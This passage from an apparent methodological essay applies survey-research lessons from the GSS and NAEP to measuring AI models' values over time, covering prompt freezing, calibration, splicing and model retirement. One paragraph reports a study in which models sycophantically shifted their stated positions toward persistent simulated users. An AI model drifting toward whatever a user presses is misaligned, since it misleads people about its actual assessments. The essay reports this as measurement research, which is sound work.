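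Smith then examined the candidates one by one, adding a few that the 1982–1987 surveys suggested. He checked whether the difference went the same way each time and whether the preceding questions could plausibly have caused it. Of 29 questions, he judged that 11 or 12 showed real context effects, 15 showed only chance differences, and two were uncertain. That is a small share of about 500 items, but the effects averaged 7.5 percentage points, and a GSS series with a steady trend takes nearly seven years to move that far. Smith also thought his count was too low, because the ballots kept closely related questions together, which are the most likely to affect each other.

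The largest effect was on whether most people can be trusted, with the share saying yes 11 points lower after three questions about crime. An earlier question can also change what an answer is about. Asking about personal finances first apparently led people to judge banks by how their own finances had changed. When those questions came first, 30% of people whose finances had improved had a great deal of confidence in banks, compared with 20% of those who had become worse off. When they didn't, the figures were 18% and 21%.

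Smith concluded that questions are most vulnerable to context effects when they are very broad, when people have no ready-made answer, or when a word in them is ambiguous. He found no context effects on basic background questions, such as age, which people can answer without searching through a lifetime of memories. Most value questions are broad, and many contain words such as "freedom" that people understand in different ways.

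### Wording, options and answer format in tests of models

Models are sensitive to some changes that most people would not notice. Johnson wrote between 6 and 20 paraphrases of each WVS item and found that answers sometimes depended on whether "God" had a capital letter or on which spelling of "organisation" she used. Her models also chose "somewhat important" more often than "moderately important" and avoided "rather important" whatever its meaning in context. A research group that corrected spelling or capitalisation between waves could unknowingly produce an apparent change in a model's religious values.

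The models in that study were old, and larger ones may be more consistent. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, put about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics to GPT-4o and several open models with at least 34 billion parameters. The models' answers varied no more across paraphrases than the human participants' answers did. This is the best evidence that wording matters less than the earlier studies suggested. But it is two years old, and the models were much more consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as national parks, than on controversial ones, such as euthanasia. A survey series on values will mostly cover controversial topics.

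The order of the answer options is a harder problem. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the options moved a model's average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is most of a step on a five-point item. The model was small, with about 3.5 billion parameters, and it was imitating people from different groups, so the figure shouldn't be applied to large models answering for themselves. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, summarises a broader study by Rupprecht and colleagues that put WVS items to 18 models under ten variations of the questions and options. Almost all of the models favoured whichever option came last.

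The form of the answer also matters. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) asked four small models 143 WVS questions and had them either give a number straight away or write a justification first. He generated the answers either by always taking the most probable next token or by sampling with some randomness. He scored each combination by its mean squared difference from the average answers of a human population, after converting every scale to run from 0 to 1.

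For scale, the score between the United States and Britain is 0.009, and the score between Germany and Iran, the most distant pair of countries he reports, is 0.069. With justification and sampling, a Mistral model scored 0.022 against American answers, about as close as one Western country is to another. With justification and no sampling, the same model scored 0.188. Taking square roots gives a typical gap of 15% of the scale in the first case and 43% in the second. A trend series that switched from the first setting to the second between waves would have shown the model moving farther from American answers than Germany is from Iran, even though the model had not changed.

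Whether a model reasons before answering can change how strong its opinions look. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models on survey answers. A chosen share of the answers matched the majority view of one group, such as Democrats, and the rest matched that of another. When the models answered directly, they sided with the better-represented group more often than the training answers did. When they reasoned first, their answers stayed close to the proportions in the training data. If a developer made reasoning the default, its model could therefore appear to have become more moderate.

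The response format can also affect answers to numerical questions. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a model simulating survey respondents was given either a choice of multiples of 10 from 0 to 100 or the option to give any number in that range. Its answers bunched around a few values with the fixed choices and spread more smoothly with the open range. The model underestimated the human average in both formats, and changing the format did not make its answers more accurate.

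Reading the probabilities of the option labels instead of collecting answers doesn't avoid these problems. Kang asked a model with four billion parameters pairs of yes-or-no questions, in both orders, and read the probabilities from its output. For 17 of 18 pairs, the model put nearly all the probability on a single answer. Swapping the labels that stood for "yes" and "no" also changed several of his conclusions about order effects. Probabilities so close to 0 or 1 may reflect only how the model handles a forced choice, even though they look like the views of a unanimous population.

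### What a fresh session removes

Question order, which the GSS has never managed to keep constant, is the easiest of these problems to solve for a model. An interviewer has to ask a person questions in some order, so adding or dropping any item changes the context of others. A researcher can ask a model each question in a fresh session, where there are no earlier questions to influence the answer. Removing five satisfaction items could not then affect answers to the happiness item, and a research group can add new questions without disturbing the old series.

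Asking each question in a separate session has two drawbacks. First, people in the GSS answered the trust question after other questions, so a model's answer to it in isolation doesn't match the conditions behind any GSS figure. This is a problem for comparing models with people, but not for comparing models with each other. Second, separate sessions can't show how one answer in a conversation fits with the next. Libovický ran his whole questionnaire in one session to find out whether a model's answers fit together as a person's do.

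Even in a fresh session, the system prompt comes before every item, so its influence doesn't cancel out when the researcher averages over the questionnaire. An instruction to be concise or to avoid taking sides works like a question that every respondent hears right before each of the other questions. If that instruction changes between waves, the answers to all items can shift together, which will look like a broad change in values. In a chat product, the company's system prompt and any stored memory of the user also come before every item.

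In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) tested how strongly an earlier conversation can influence a model's answers about its values. They had 21 models hold a short conversation about grammar, chess, history, a joke or a poem before answering a questionnaire on ten basic values. They asked each item separately after the same conversation, so no answer could affect the next. For each topic, they ranked the ten values by the model's scores, then correlated the rankings across topics. A correlation of 1 would mean that the topic made no difference to the order of the model's values.

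The most stable model reached 0.84, and Llama-2-70b-chat reached 0.47. None of the conversations was related to values. These models are several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence of the size of the effect today. The spread between models is more useful, because it means the same opening conversation can disturb one version much more than another.

Deliberate pressure has larger effects. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) followed 300 conversations in which simulated users argued for a position with ten models. A grader classified each reply as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or refusing. Only 31.5% of the conversations had the same classification at the fifth turn as at the first, and in 44% the model's reply did not match the user's position at first but did by the end. Many of these shifts began from a statement that an AI holds no opinions,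 so they are not all reversals of a view. Still, a test based on the first reply would give very different results for the same model than one based on the fifth.

By contrast, *PoliticsBench* (2026) found that models' broad political tendencies stayed relatively stable over a four-stage role-play, although the models took clearer positions in the later stages. The two findings are compatible, because a user who keeps pushing in one direction can lead the model that way, while a staged role-play mainly gives it more occasions to take a position. According to *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), much of the research on shifting beliefs in models has used adversarial methods, so the published effects are probably larger than those in ordinary use.

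The context also includes anything the model can infer about the user. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) found that models were more receptive to arguments from left-leaning users than from right-leaning ones, both in debates reconstructed from a website and in controlled experiments. Further training on different political material could substantially change this pattern. A test that reveals anything about the user therefore has to reveal the same information in every wave.

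A researcher who wants to track values in the middle of a conversation has a harder choice. If each model version writes its own replies, the versions reach the test question after different conversations. If the researcher writes both sides in advance, the context is identical, but the script attributes words to the newer model that it might never have produced. Scripting the conversation keeps to the First Law, while letting each model write its own replies is closer to what users experience. A group with enough money could do both.

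### What to freeze and what to log

Researchers running a series on model values need to freeze each of the following parts of the instrument so that it stays the same between waves, and log it so that someone else can check that it did.

| Part of the instrument | What to freeze | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Route to the model | Chat product or programming interface; web search and other tools on or off | Exact model snapshot and date of testing |
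| Text before the question | System prompt; earlier turns, if any; no stored memory of users | Everything sent to the model, including text that software added |
| Question | Language, spelling, capitals and punctuation | The full text as sent |
| Answer options | Wording, labels, order or rule for varying it, middle option, "don't know" option | The order and labels used for each answer |
| Form of answer | Label, number or free text; direct or after reasoning; amount of reasoning | The complete reply |
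| Sampling | Temperature and related settings; length limit; number of repetitions | Empty replies, refusals and repeated attempts |
| Scoring | Parser rules; grader snapshot and its instructions | Every score, with the version of the grader that gave it |

Much of this is easy to automate. *QSTN* (2025), a software package for giving questionnaires to models, has settings for the order of questions and options, the style of labels, and whether to offer a "don't know" answer or a middle category. Default settings can change when the package is updated, so the log should record the values used as well as the software's name and version.

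The marriage item shows why it is useful to log the full text that reached the model. The GSS documentation gave the intended wording, but for years nobody compared it with what interviewers were reading out. A test script can compare each prompt with the previous wave's, character by character, and stop if they differ. This check takes seconds and would have caught the missing "should" before the first interview. It has to run on the final text, because the software that prepares a conversation for a model may add a default system prompt or the current date after the researcher's template is complete.

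The Detroit coders could show that a trend was false only because somebody had saved the answers from 1955. Complete replies from AI models are worth keeping for the same reason, and they take up very little storage. If a research group stores only scores and later finds that its grader was too generous, it can't regrade the replies, and the old snapshot may no longer be available to answer again.

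Researchers can't control every setting. A developer may withdraw a temperature setting or make reasoning compulsory in a new model. Researchers then can't follow the First Law, and the honest course is to mark the change in the published series at the wave where it happened.

### One frozen prompt or a frozen set

One objection to strict repetition is that if answers depend on the spelling of a word, a series built on one frozen prompt may track a quirk of that prompt. Suppose a new version of a model approves of a policy ten points more often than the old one under the frozen wording, but no more often under any of four other reasonable wordings. The rise is real and reproducible, but it isn't a change in the model's attitude to the policy. The worry is more than theoretical, since Mistral-7B's answers to the portraits never varied until the prompt changed.

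The objection is a good reason to avoid relying on a single prompt, but researchers can still freeze their wordings. A research group can write several wordings for each item, freeze the whole set, and publish the average answer. The First Law then applies to the set. Johnson found that her sets of paraphrases gave more stable results that were easier to replicate.

A set also provides something that a single prompt cannot, which is a measure of how far the change depends on the wording. Let dⱼ be the change between two versions under wording j, and let there be k wordings. The average change and its standard error are

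D = (d₁ + … + d_k)/k  SE = s/√k

where s is the standard deviation of the changes. Suppose that five wordings show changes of 10, 1, −2, 0 and 1 points. The average is 2 points with a standard error of 2.1, so the data don't establish any general change. If the changes are 3, 2, 1, 2 and 2 points, the average is again 2, but the standard error is only 0.3. A group that had frozen only the first wording would have reported a rise of 10 points in one case and 3 in the other, with no way of knowing which result to trust.

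Writing the set of paraphrases takes care, because a paraphrase can change the question. A quick check would miss the difference between "Homosexual couples have the right to marry" and the claim that they should have it. Moore and colleagues had GPT-4 generate their paraphrases and then read all of the English ones themselves. Among 657 controversial questions, they found only three paraphrases that altered the meaning, all subtly. In one pair, one version asked whether the government "should" provide a path to citizenship and the other asked whether doing so was the government's "responsibility". Errors at that rate will not spoil an average, but somebody has to look for them before the first wave, because removing a bad paraphrase later changes the measure.

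The same logic applies to the order of the options, and a common remedy is to use both orders. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) uses two versions of every prompt, one with options from "very much like me" to "not like me at all" and one with the reverse. Averaging the two removes the effect of a preference for the first or last position if the model's own view is evenly balanced. If it isn't, the average can still show a false trend.

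An old version of a model might agree with a statement 80% of the time, whichever order the options are in. A new version has the same preference, but half of the time it ignores the content and picks the last option. When "agree" comes last, the new version agrees 90% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8). When "agree" comes first, it agrees 40% of the time (0.5 × 0.8). The average is 65%, so the series falls by 15 points even though the model's preference is unchanged when it responds to the content. The gap between the two orders grows from 0 to 50 points, which suggests that option order is affecting the answers, but readers can't see this if only the average is published.

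Versions can likewise differ in how easily a prompt sways them. Liu, Xu and colleagues tried to shift the answers of fine-tuned models without changing their weights. One intervention reversed 58% of answers in models that had been politically neutral throughout their training, but only 2% in models that had leaned Republican throughout. A fixed system prompt could similarly have almost no effect on an opinionated version but shift its more neutral successor several points to one side. Testing every version with the same two or three system prompts, and reporting the results for each, would show whether the change between versions depends on the prompt.

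## Testing a new instrument and joining it to the old series

A research group that freezes its instrument will still have to change it eventually. A developer may remove a setting, a grader may become unavailable, or a word may fall out of use. Smith advises survey teams never to replace an old measure without first running it alongside the new one, to find out how much the results would differ even if opinion had not changed.

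### Split ballots

A split ballot makes this comparison within a single sample. The survey team writes the new version of a question, leaves the rest of the questionnaire alone, and lets chance decide which version each respondent gets. Random assignment makes the two groups alike in age, politics and everything else, apart from accidents of the draw, so any larger difference in their answers must come from the wording. If p₁ is the share who agree with the old version and p₂ the share who agree with the new one, in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the estimated wording effect and its standard error are

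w = p₂ − p₁  SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

With 1,000 people in each group and answers near 50%, the standard error of the difference between the groups is 2.2 points, so the effect must exceed about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. The threshold is somewhat higher in a survey like the GSS, which samples clusters of neighbours, because neighbours tend to give similar answers.

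The General Social Survey (GSS) has run one split ballot for decades. It asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on a list of problems. From 1984, interviewers asked one part of the sample about "welfare" and another about "assistance to the poor". The title of Smith's 1987 analysis, *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter*, suggests that respondents were more favorable to spending when the question avoided the word "welfare". Several other items also have two versions, partly because the original crime item used the phrase "rising crime rate" and the rate later stopped rising. The GSS's *Appendix P* lists these pairs side by side up to 2018.

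Running both versions permanently gives two unbroken series, so nobody has to join them. But each series uses only half the sample, which raises its standard error by about 41%. Four items in the list, on mass transit, parks, roads and Social Security, have the same wording on both forms and so provide a check. If the two groups differ on these items by more than chance would explain, either the assignment went wrong or the neighbouring questions influenced the answers.

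Most split ballots are temporary, and the survey team has to judge afterwards whether the new version is close enough to the old one. *An Experiment on Gender-Neutral Wording Changes for the Free Expression Items* (Morgan, 2024) evaluates a change to 18 GSS items about whether people would let an atheist, a racist, a communist and three other types of people give a speech, teach in a college or have a book in the public library. In the items about communists, the new wording replaces "a man who admits he is a Communist" and "he" with "a self-identified Communist" and "this person". The GSS Board feared that the gendered wording would discourage some people from answering.

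The new wording lowered support for letting the communist speak by 3.7 points in 2021 (standard error 2.3) and raised it by 0.4 points in 2022 (standard error 3.8). For a Muslim clergyman who preaches hatred of the United States, described in the new wording as an Islamic religious leader, the change lowered support for letting him speak by 0.6 points in 2021 and 6.3 points in 2022. Morgan found no consistent pattern and proposed making the new wordings standard from 2026, unless the 2024 data showed something unexpected.

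That is a sensible decision about a questionnaire, but it doesn't show that the wording effect is zero. Weighting the two estimates for the communist's speech by their precision gives −2.6 points with a standard error of 2.0, so a true effect of −6 points is still possible. Support for letting him speak grew by about half a point a year between 2008 and 2018, so even a drop of 2.6 points would cancel five years of the trend. A team that switches wordings should publish the estimated effect whether or not it is significant, so that readers can allow for it. Estimating such an effect to within one point either way would take about 16,000 answers to each form, which is far too many for a social survey but not for a test of an AI model.

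### When the assignment isn't random

A split ballot depends on assigning forms at random. The GSS has twice failed to do this because of the same mistake. Interviewers list the adults in a household from oldest to youngest, and a label tells them which one to interview. From 1978 to 1985, the labels for two-adult households alternated between the older and the younger adult. In years with two forms, the forms also alternated between X and Y. Either pattern alone would have been harmless, but they ran in step, so the older adult always got form X and the younger always got form Y.

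Because husbands are usually older than their wives, form X went mostly to husbands and form Y mostly to wives. Smith and Peterson (1986) report in *Problems in Form Randomization on the General Social Surveys* that in 1985 the share of men was 24.6 percentage points higher on form X than on form Y. The fault affected about 60% of respondents in years with two forms and about 10% in years with three. The GSS then published a weight to correct for it and, in Appendix P, still tells users to apply that weight.

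*Assignment Error by Ballot and Form* (Christian, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the fault recurred in 2002, 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018, when the questionnaire version again depended on the age order of household members. In 2002 this affected only the three ballots, not the two forms. In 2018, women made up 61.3% of the people who got form X, compared with 53.8% after correction. Two outside researchers, Judith Seltzer and Megan Sweeney, noticed the imbalance in late 2021, nineteen years after the first of these surveys.

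The errors were mostly small. New weights changed the results by an average of 0.42 points on questions that only some respondents had received, though four questions changed by three points or more. Wording experiments were the most vulnerable because they compare one form directly with the other. The error is roughly the imbalance between the forms multiplied by the difference in opinion between the groups. If the share of men is 25 points higher on form X, and men are 10 points more likely than women to agree with a statement, the fault adds 2.5 points to the apparent wording effect.

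A script that tests an AI model can have a similar fault. Suppose it sends every request with the old form in the morning and every request with the new form in the afternoon, and the developer updates its servers at noon. The update will look like a wording effect. Choosing the form at random for each request avoids this. It also helps to compare the two sets of requests afterwards on anything that should match, such as the time of day and the number of failed replies. The GSS team could have found its fault in 2002 by counting men and women on each ballot within households of the same size.

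### Does each form show the same trend?

A team that uses a wording effect measured at one date to join two series has to assume that the effect stays the same afterwards. Schuman and Scott (1988) could check this assumption in *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* because the GSS ran the same two split ballots in 1974 and 1982.

In one experiment, half of the sample was asked to agree or disagree that most men are better suited emotionally for politics than most women. The other half chose whether men are better suited, both are equally suited, or women are better suited. The second experiment asked whether local courts deal too harshly or not harshly enough with criminals. One version of the question included, in its wording, the option of not having enough information to say.

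| Answer | Form | 1974 | 1982 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men better suited | Agree or disagree | 47.0% | 37.7% | −9.3 |
| Men better suited | Choice of three | 33.1% | 24.4% | −8.7 |
| Courts not harsh enough | Standard | 77.9% | 86.2% | +8.3 |
| Courts not harsh enough | "Not enough information" offered | 60.3% | 76.3% | +16.0 |

The two wordings of the politics item gave results about 14 points apart in 1974 and 13 points apart in 1982, but the results for both fell by about nine points between those years. A researcher who used either wording in both years would therefore have found the same trend. Switching wordings between the two years would have produced an apparent fall of 23 points or a rise of five, depending on which wording came first.

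The usual check on the assumption is a form-by-time test, which asks whether the wording effect changed between the two dates:

t = (change on the new form) − (change on the old form)

The squared standard error of t is the sum of the squared standard errors of all four percentages. For the politics item, t is 0.6 points, with a standard error of about 3.5. This is compatible with a constant wording effect, but also with one that changed by seven points, which is nearly as large as the trend itself. A form-by-time test is always weaker than the test for the wording effect because four groups contribute error instead of two.

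The courts item shows why the team's definition of "the same" matters. Schuman and Scott again found no significant interaction between form and time, although the raw percentages suggest one. On the filtered form, which offered people a way out of answering, 29.0% took it in 1974 and 14.4% in 1982. On the form without the offer, "don't know" fell from 6.8% to 3.8%. The gap between the forms therefore shrank from 22.2 to 10.6 points, a change nearly five times its standard error. But their test compares odds, here the share who say "don't know" divided by the share who give an answer. Those odds were 5.6 times as high on the filtered form in 1974 and 4.3 times as high in 1982, a difference that chance could produce.

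Joining the series in percentage points would have produced a large error. Suppose a team had used the standard form in 1974, measured the wording effect that year, and used only the filtered form in 1982. Adding the 17.6-point difference to the 1982 result of 76.3% would have given 93.9%, but the standard form actually gave 86.2%. Adding the difference in log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], would have come much closer, at 88.2%. Leaving out the "don't know" replies also works. Among people with an opinion, the share who wanted harsher courts rose from 83.6% to 89.5% on the standard form and from 84.9% to 89.1% on the filtered form. Refusals in a series on AI models need the same care as "don't know" replies.

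A wording effect can be steady on average and still differ between groups. In 1982, the two politics forms differed by 22 points among people who had left school before the twelfth year and by four among those who had gone beyond it. The published version, *Response Effects Over Time* (Schuman and Scott, 1989), concludes that the relationship between education and the answers depends on which form is used. As a population becomes better educated, the overall wording effect can therefore shrink even if it stays the same within every group. The 1982 survey was one of those with the faulty assignment, and the 1988 report mentions no correction for it, but the fault could hardly have produced a gap of 13 points.

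Schuman and Scott warn that not every kind of wording change is guaranteed to have a constant effect. Assuming a constant effect is even riskier for AI models, because a newly pretrained model may share no weights with the one it replaces, whereas most Americans in the 1982 survey were already adults in 1974. The fine-tuned models of Liu, Xu and colleagues differed greatly in how far a single intervention moved them, even though they had started from the same base models.

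### Joining the two series

Survey researchers call running the old and new forms side by side "calibration", and they call using the measured difference to join the two series a "splice". In an invented example, a survey uses only the old form of a question before wave 3, both forms in wave 3, and only the new form in wave 4. In each wave, 1,000 people answer each form in use.

| | Old form | New form |
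|---|---|---|
| Wave 3 | 62% | 55% |
| Wave 4 | not asked | 58% |

Somebody who overlooks the change of form will see 62% followed by 58% and report a fall of four points. Comparing like with like gives 55% and 58%, a rise of three points. The standard error of that rise is

√(0.55 × 0.45/1,000 + 0.58 × 0.42/1,000) = 0.022, or 2.2 points

The 95% interval runs from about −1 to +7, so the data rule out a four-point fall on the new form but don't establish a rise. To join the two series, the team adds the seven-point wording effect to the new form's result and plots wave 4 at 65% on the old scale.

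The splice makes longer comparisons less certain. If the old form gave 60% in wave 2, the spliced rise from wave 2 to wave 4 is five points, but its standard error is 3.1 points because it depends on four samples, including both calibration samples. Without a change of form, the standard error would have been 2.2. Later waves don't reduce this extra error, since every comparison across the join uses the same calibration, and each further splice adds more error. Larger calibration samples do reduce it. With 4,000 answers to each form at wave 3, the standard error of the five-point rise would fall to 2.5.

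Some calibrations only require coding the same answers twice. The GSS records people's occupations in their own words, and coders then assign each reply a number from the census list. When the census adopted a fundamentally different list around 1980, the GSS kept using the old codes through 1990 and added the new ones in 1988, so every occupation recorded from 1988 to 1990 has both codes. Because both codes describe the same reply, any difference comes from the coding scheme or the coders.

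This is the best example to follow when replacing a grader in a series on AI values, and it is more precise than a split ballot. Suppose an old grader counts 62% of 1,000 stored replies as endorsing a view and a new grader counts 55%. If their grades differ on 9% of the replies (8% that only the old grader counts and 1% that only the new one counts), the standard error of the seven-point difference is 0.9 points. If each grader had graded a separate set of 1,000 replies, it would be 2.2 points. A research group that has kept its replies from every wave can regrade them all, as the Detroit coders did with the answers from 1955, so that it doesn't have to assume the difference between graders is constant.

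A break in a series is easiest to repair when the change loses no information. When the GSS refined its codes for religion, it kept the same question and made sure that the new codes could be combined into the old ones. A group that expands its grader's answer categories from three to seven can do the same if each new category falls entirely within one old category.

Some old and new series can't be joined even after careful experiments. The GSS asks people whether their health is excellent, good, fair or poor, while most American health surveys also offer "very good". *The Impact of Alternative Response Scales on Measuring Self-ratings of Health* (Smith, 2008) collected six comparisons of the two scales. The extra option reduced the share of "excellent" by 4.9 to 16.8 percentage points. Three of the comparisons were between different surveys, but even in the experiments the drop ranged from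 4.9 to 12.0 points. No single correction would be safe, and Smith concluded that trends in the upper categories can't be followed across the two scales.

The two lowest categories, "fair" and "poor", hardly changed, so a researcher can still compare them with all the others combined. Smith also checked whether the finer scale was useful. Across the 2002 and 2004 GSS surveys, the average correlation between health and other characteristics was 0.130 with four options and 0.132 with five.

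### A fixed series beside a changing one

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American schoolchildren, kept two series rather than splicing a new test onto the old series and retiring the old form on a set date. *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (Haertel, 2016) explains that a new contractor redesigned the tests in 1983 and changed so much that nobody could be sure the new results were comparable with those of the 1970s. NAEP therefore kept a reduced version of the old tests, called the Long-Term Trend, alongside a main assessment that could change with what schools teach.

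The fixed series kept the old procedures as well as the old content. Pupils still heard the questions read aloud on a tape that set the pace, and each age group still took its test in the same season. This produced a record going back to the early 1970s, while the current main series began in 1990 for mathematics and in 1992 for reading. Even so, an implausibly large fall in reading scores in 1986 showed that artificial breaks could still occur in the fixed series.

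The two series' trend lines don't quite match over the years that both cover. They could both be right, because they test different content, but a reader can't simply use one to fill a gap in the other.

When the fixed series needed new procedures, partly to accommodate pupils with disabilities, NAEP tested two groups of pupils in 2003–04, one under the old procedures and one under the new. The results differed by only a few points, and NAEP reported both on the existing scale. The science tests, however, ended after 1999 because their material was out of date and nobody could see how to write comparable replacements. Money was also a problem, and by 2016 NAEP had twice postponed the next round of the fixed series.

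The arrangement suits AI models well because money is much less of an obstacle. A research group can keep a core of frozen prompts, with a grader that it stores itself, and run it cheaply on each new model version. It can change its main questionnaire freely, adding new dilemmas and longer conversations as people find new uses for the systems. If the two series start to diverge, the group can look for the items responsible, since the same models have answered both.

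### Old models can answer new questions

In human surveys, researchers have to calibrate a new instrument while it overlaps with the old one, because they cannot return to the sample of 1974 with a question written in 1982. But they can give a stored model snapshot a question written years after its release. They can also give every form to the same snapshot, so they do not need to divide respondents into groups.

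People can also answer both forms, but answering the first may affect their answers to the second. The smallest drop in "excellent" health, 4.9 points, came from an experiment in which the same people answered both scales in one interview. The drop may have been smaller because they wanted to stay consistent, but this experiment was also the only one limited to people with jobs. A model given the second form in a fresh session has no earlier answers to stay consistent with.

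The wave 3 and wave 4 example looks different when the respondents are model snapshots, because the newer snapshot can also answer the old form. Suppose it gives 58% on both forms.

| | Old form | New form |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot from wave 3 | 62% | 55% |
| Snapshot from wave 4 | 58% | 58% |

Now the old form shows a fall of four points and the new form a rise of three. Both figures are correct, but the direction of the change depends on the question because the older snapshot responded to the difference in wording and the newer one doesn't. A splice would have shown only the three-point rise, with no sign of the fall, because splicing assumes that the seven-point wording effect still holds. The form-by-time test gives a difference of seven points, with a standard error of 3.1 at 1,000 answers per cell and 1.0 at 10,000. The group should then publish both series and say that the model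 versions differ mainly in how they respond to wording.

Testing every snapshot on every form therefore lets a group measure what it would otherwise have to assume. It also lets the group extend a new series backwards. If the group writes a better item in 2028, it can put the item to stored snapshots from 2025, 2026 and 2027 and publish four points at once. The item's later publication will not have influenced these snapshots, but the group has to test them all under the same settings.

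Capability testing offers a precedent. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of task that a model completes half of the time, where length is the time a skilled human needs. When it introduced a new set of tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it re-measured older models on those tasks. GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, therefore appear on the same scale, at 3.5 and 214 minutes. METR didn't have to estimate a correction to join the new results to the old ones. It changed the instrument again in March 2026, when it revised its statistical assumptions. This affected some models more than others, lowering the values for recent models by up to 20%.

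Sometimes new models can't be tested with the old settings. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, Claude 4.7 and later models return an error if a researcher sets a non-default temperature. A series that has always used temperature zero can't continue with these models. But older models can also run at the default temperature. A group could retest them at that setting and build a new series that covers both old and new models, but it would have to do so before the older models are withdrawn.

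### How long old models remain available

These advantages last only as long as somebody can run the old snapshot. Requests to retired Claude models fail, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI gave notice on 1 October 2026 that it would shut down GPT-5.1 six months later. *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gives a shutdown date of 11 December 2026 for the GPT-5 snapshot of August 2025. The table shows how long several snapshots last, counting from the date in their names.

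| Snapshot | Date in its name | Actual or planned retirement | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 |
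| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 1 April 2027 | 17 |

A research group that tested models every two years, as the GSS surveys people, would find only one of these still available at the next wave, and with the WVS's five-year gaps it would find none. The dates for Claude apply to platforms that Anthropic runs. Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own dates, so a snapshot may stay available somewhat longer there, but switching platforms changes how researchers access the model and would require a separate calibration. Researchers who have fine-tuned an OpenAI model lose their fine-tuned version when OpenAI shuts down the underlying model.

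Retiring a model doesn't require deleting it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It lists limits on research as one downside of retiring models and says that keeping the weights would let it make past models available again. Zvi Mowshowitz's impression, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, was that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI developers.

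Stored weights are useful to outside researchers only if they can send the model questions. So far, Anthropic has allowed this for one retired model. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that Claude Opus 3 remains open to paying users of the company's chat product, and to others who apply for access through the programming interface. Anthropic intends to grant these requests liberally but doesn't promise the same for later models, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves.

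A few thousand questions once a year would be enough for a value survey, so a model would not need to stay in continuous service. The developer could run the questions itself on stored weights and return the replies without letting the weights leave the company. Outsiders would then have to trust that it had used the right snapshot and settings. The group could partly check this by including some old questions whose earlier results it knows.

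Models with openly published weights avoid the access problem because anyone can store a copy. A group could include one or two of them in every wave for this reason alone. But a stored copy needs software to run, and that software changes. A new release may format the conversation differently, compress the weights to save memory, or add numbers in a different order, which slightly alters the token scores. In a LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, one commenter suggested that restarting an old model could be costly if its software is hard to reinstall. Other old programs have the same problem. Storing the complete software environment with the weights reduces it, though the environment may not run on future hardware.

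Researchers should repeat a fixed set of old questions before asking a stored snapshot anything new. Since the weights can't change, the answers should match the earlier ones within sampling error. If 62% of 10,000 answers endorsed a statement in 2026 and 58% of 10,000 do in 2030, the difference is nearly six times its standard error, and the researchers should look for a change in the software. They can treat the answers to new questions as those the model would have given in 2026 only if the snapshot reproduces the old results.

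Researchers can't inspect the software on a developer's own servers, so they have to rely on names and release notes, and the names can mislead. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI changed the model behind its "chat-latest" label, which follows whatever model ChatGPT offers paying users. The next day, it added a faster mode for GPT-6.1 Sol under that model's existing name. A faster mode may leave the answers unchanged, but a research group should confirm that with its fixed questions. The forum user who asked about GPT-5 mini wanted to know whether the undated name would keep working after the dated snapshot shut down, and which model it would then reach. If a developer switches such a name to another model, a series that uses it will continue with a different respondent and no error message.

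A company can also remove a model from its chat product before removing it from the programming interface. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but announced no change to the interface at that time. Researchers could still question the model, but not in the form most of its users had known. Anyone running a series on the chat product would have needed to calibrate the two routes against each other before that date.

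The notice period is thus the last reliable chance to calibrate. As soon as a developer announces a retirement, a research group can put every form of every item to the departing model and its likely successors, with many more repetitions than in a normal wave. It can also try out questions it may use later. Anthropic already interviews its models before retiring them and keeps the transcripts, but those interviews cover the model's development and its preferences about future models, so they can't replace a value questionnaire. After the model is gone, researchers can still calibrate new graders on its stored replies, but they can no longer put new questions to it.

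## Telling an artificial break from a real change

Calibration protects a series when the survey team knows that it is about to change something. Often, though, the team sees an odd result first and then has to work out whether the population or the measurement changed. This happened in 1987 to the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the American testing programme that runs a fixed series alongside a changing one.

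### The fall in reading scores

NAEP's 1984 tests showed that pupils read better than in 1971, although progress had levelled off in the 1980s. The 1986 results showed steep drops among 9- and 17-year-olds. As Rothman (1988) reported in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*, NAEP postponed a report on reading trends due in September 1987 because its staff did not believe the figures. Their director, Archie Lapointe, argued that everybody would have noticed a real decline of that size.

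The staff also had more specific reasons to doubt the decline. Scores looked normal among 13-year-olds and in the other subjects tested, and test publishers and state officials had seen no similar decline on their own reading tests. A real collapse in reading would almost certainly have affected the middle age group and shown up on the other reading tests they asked about.

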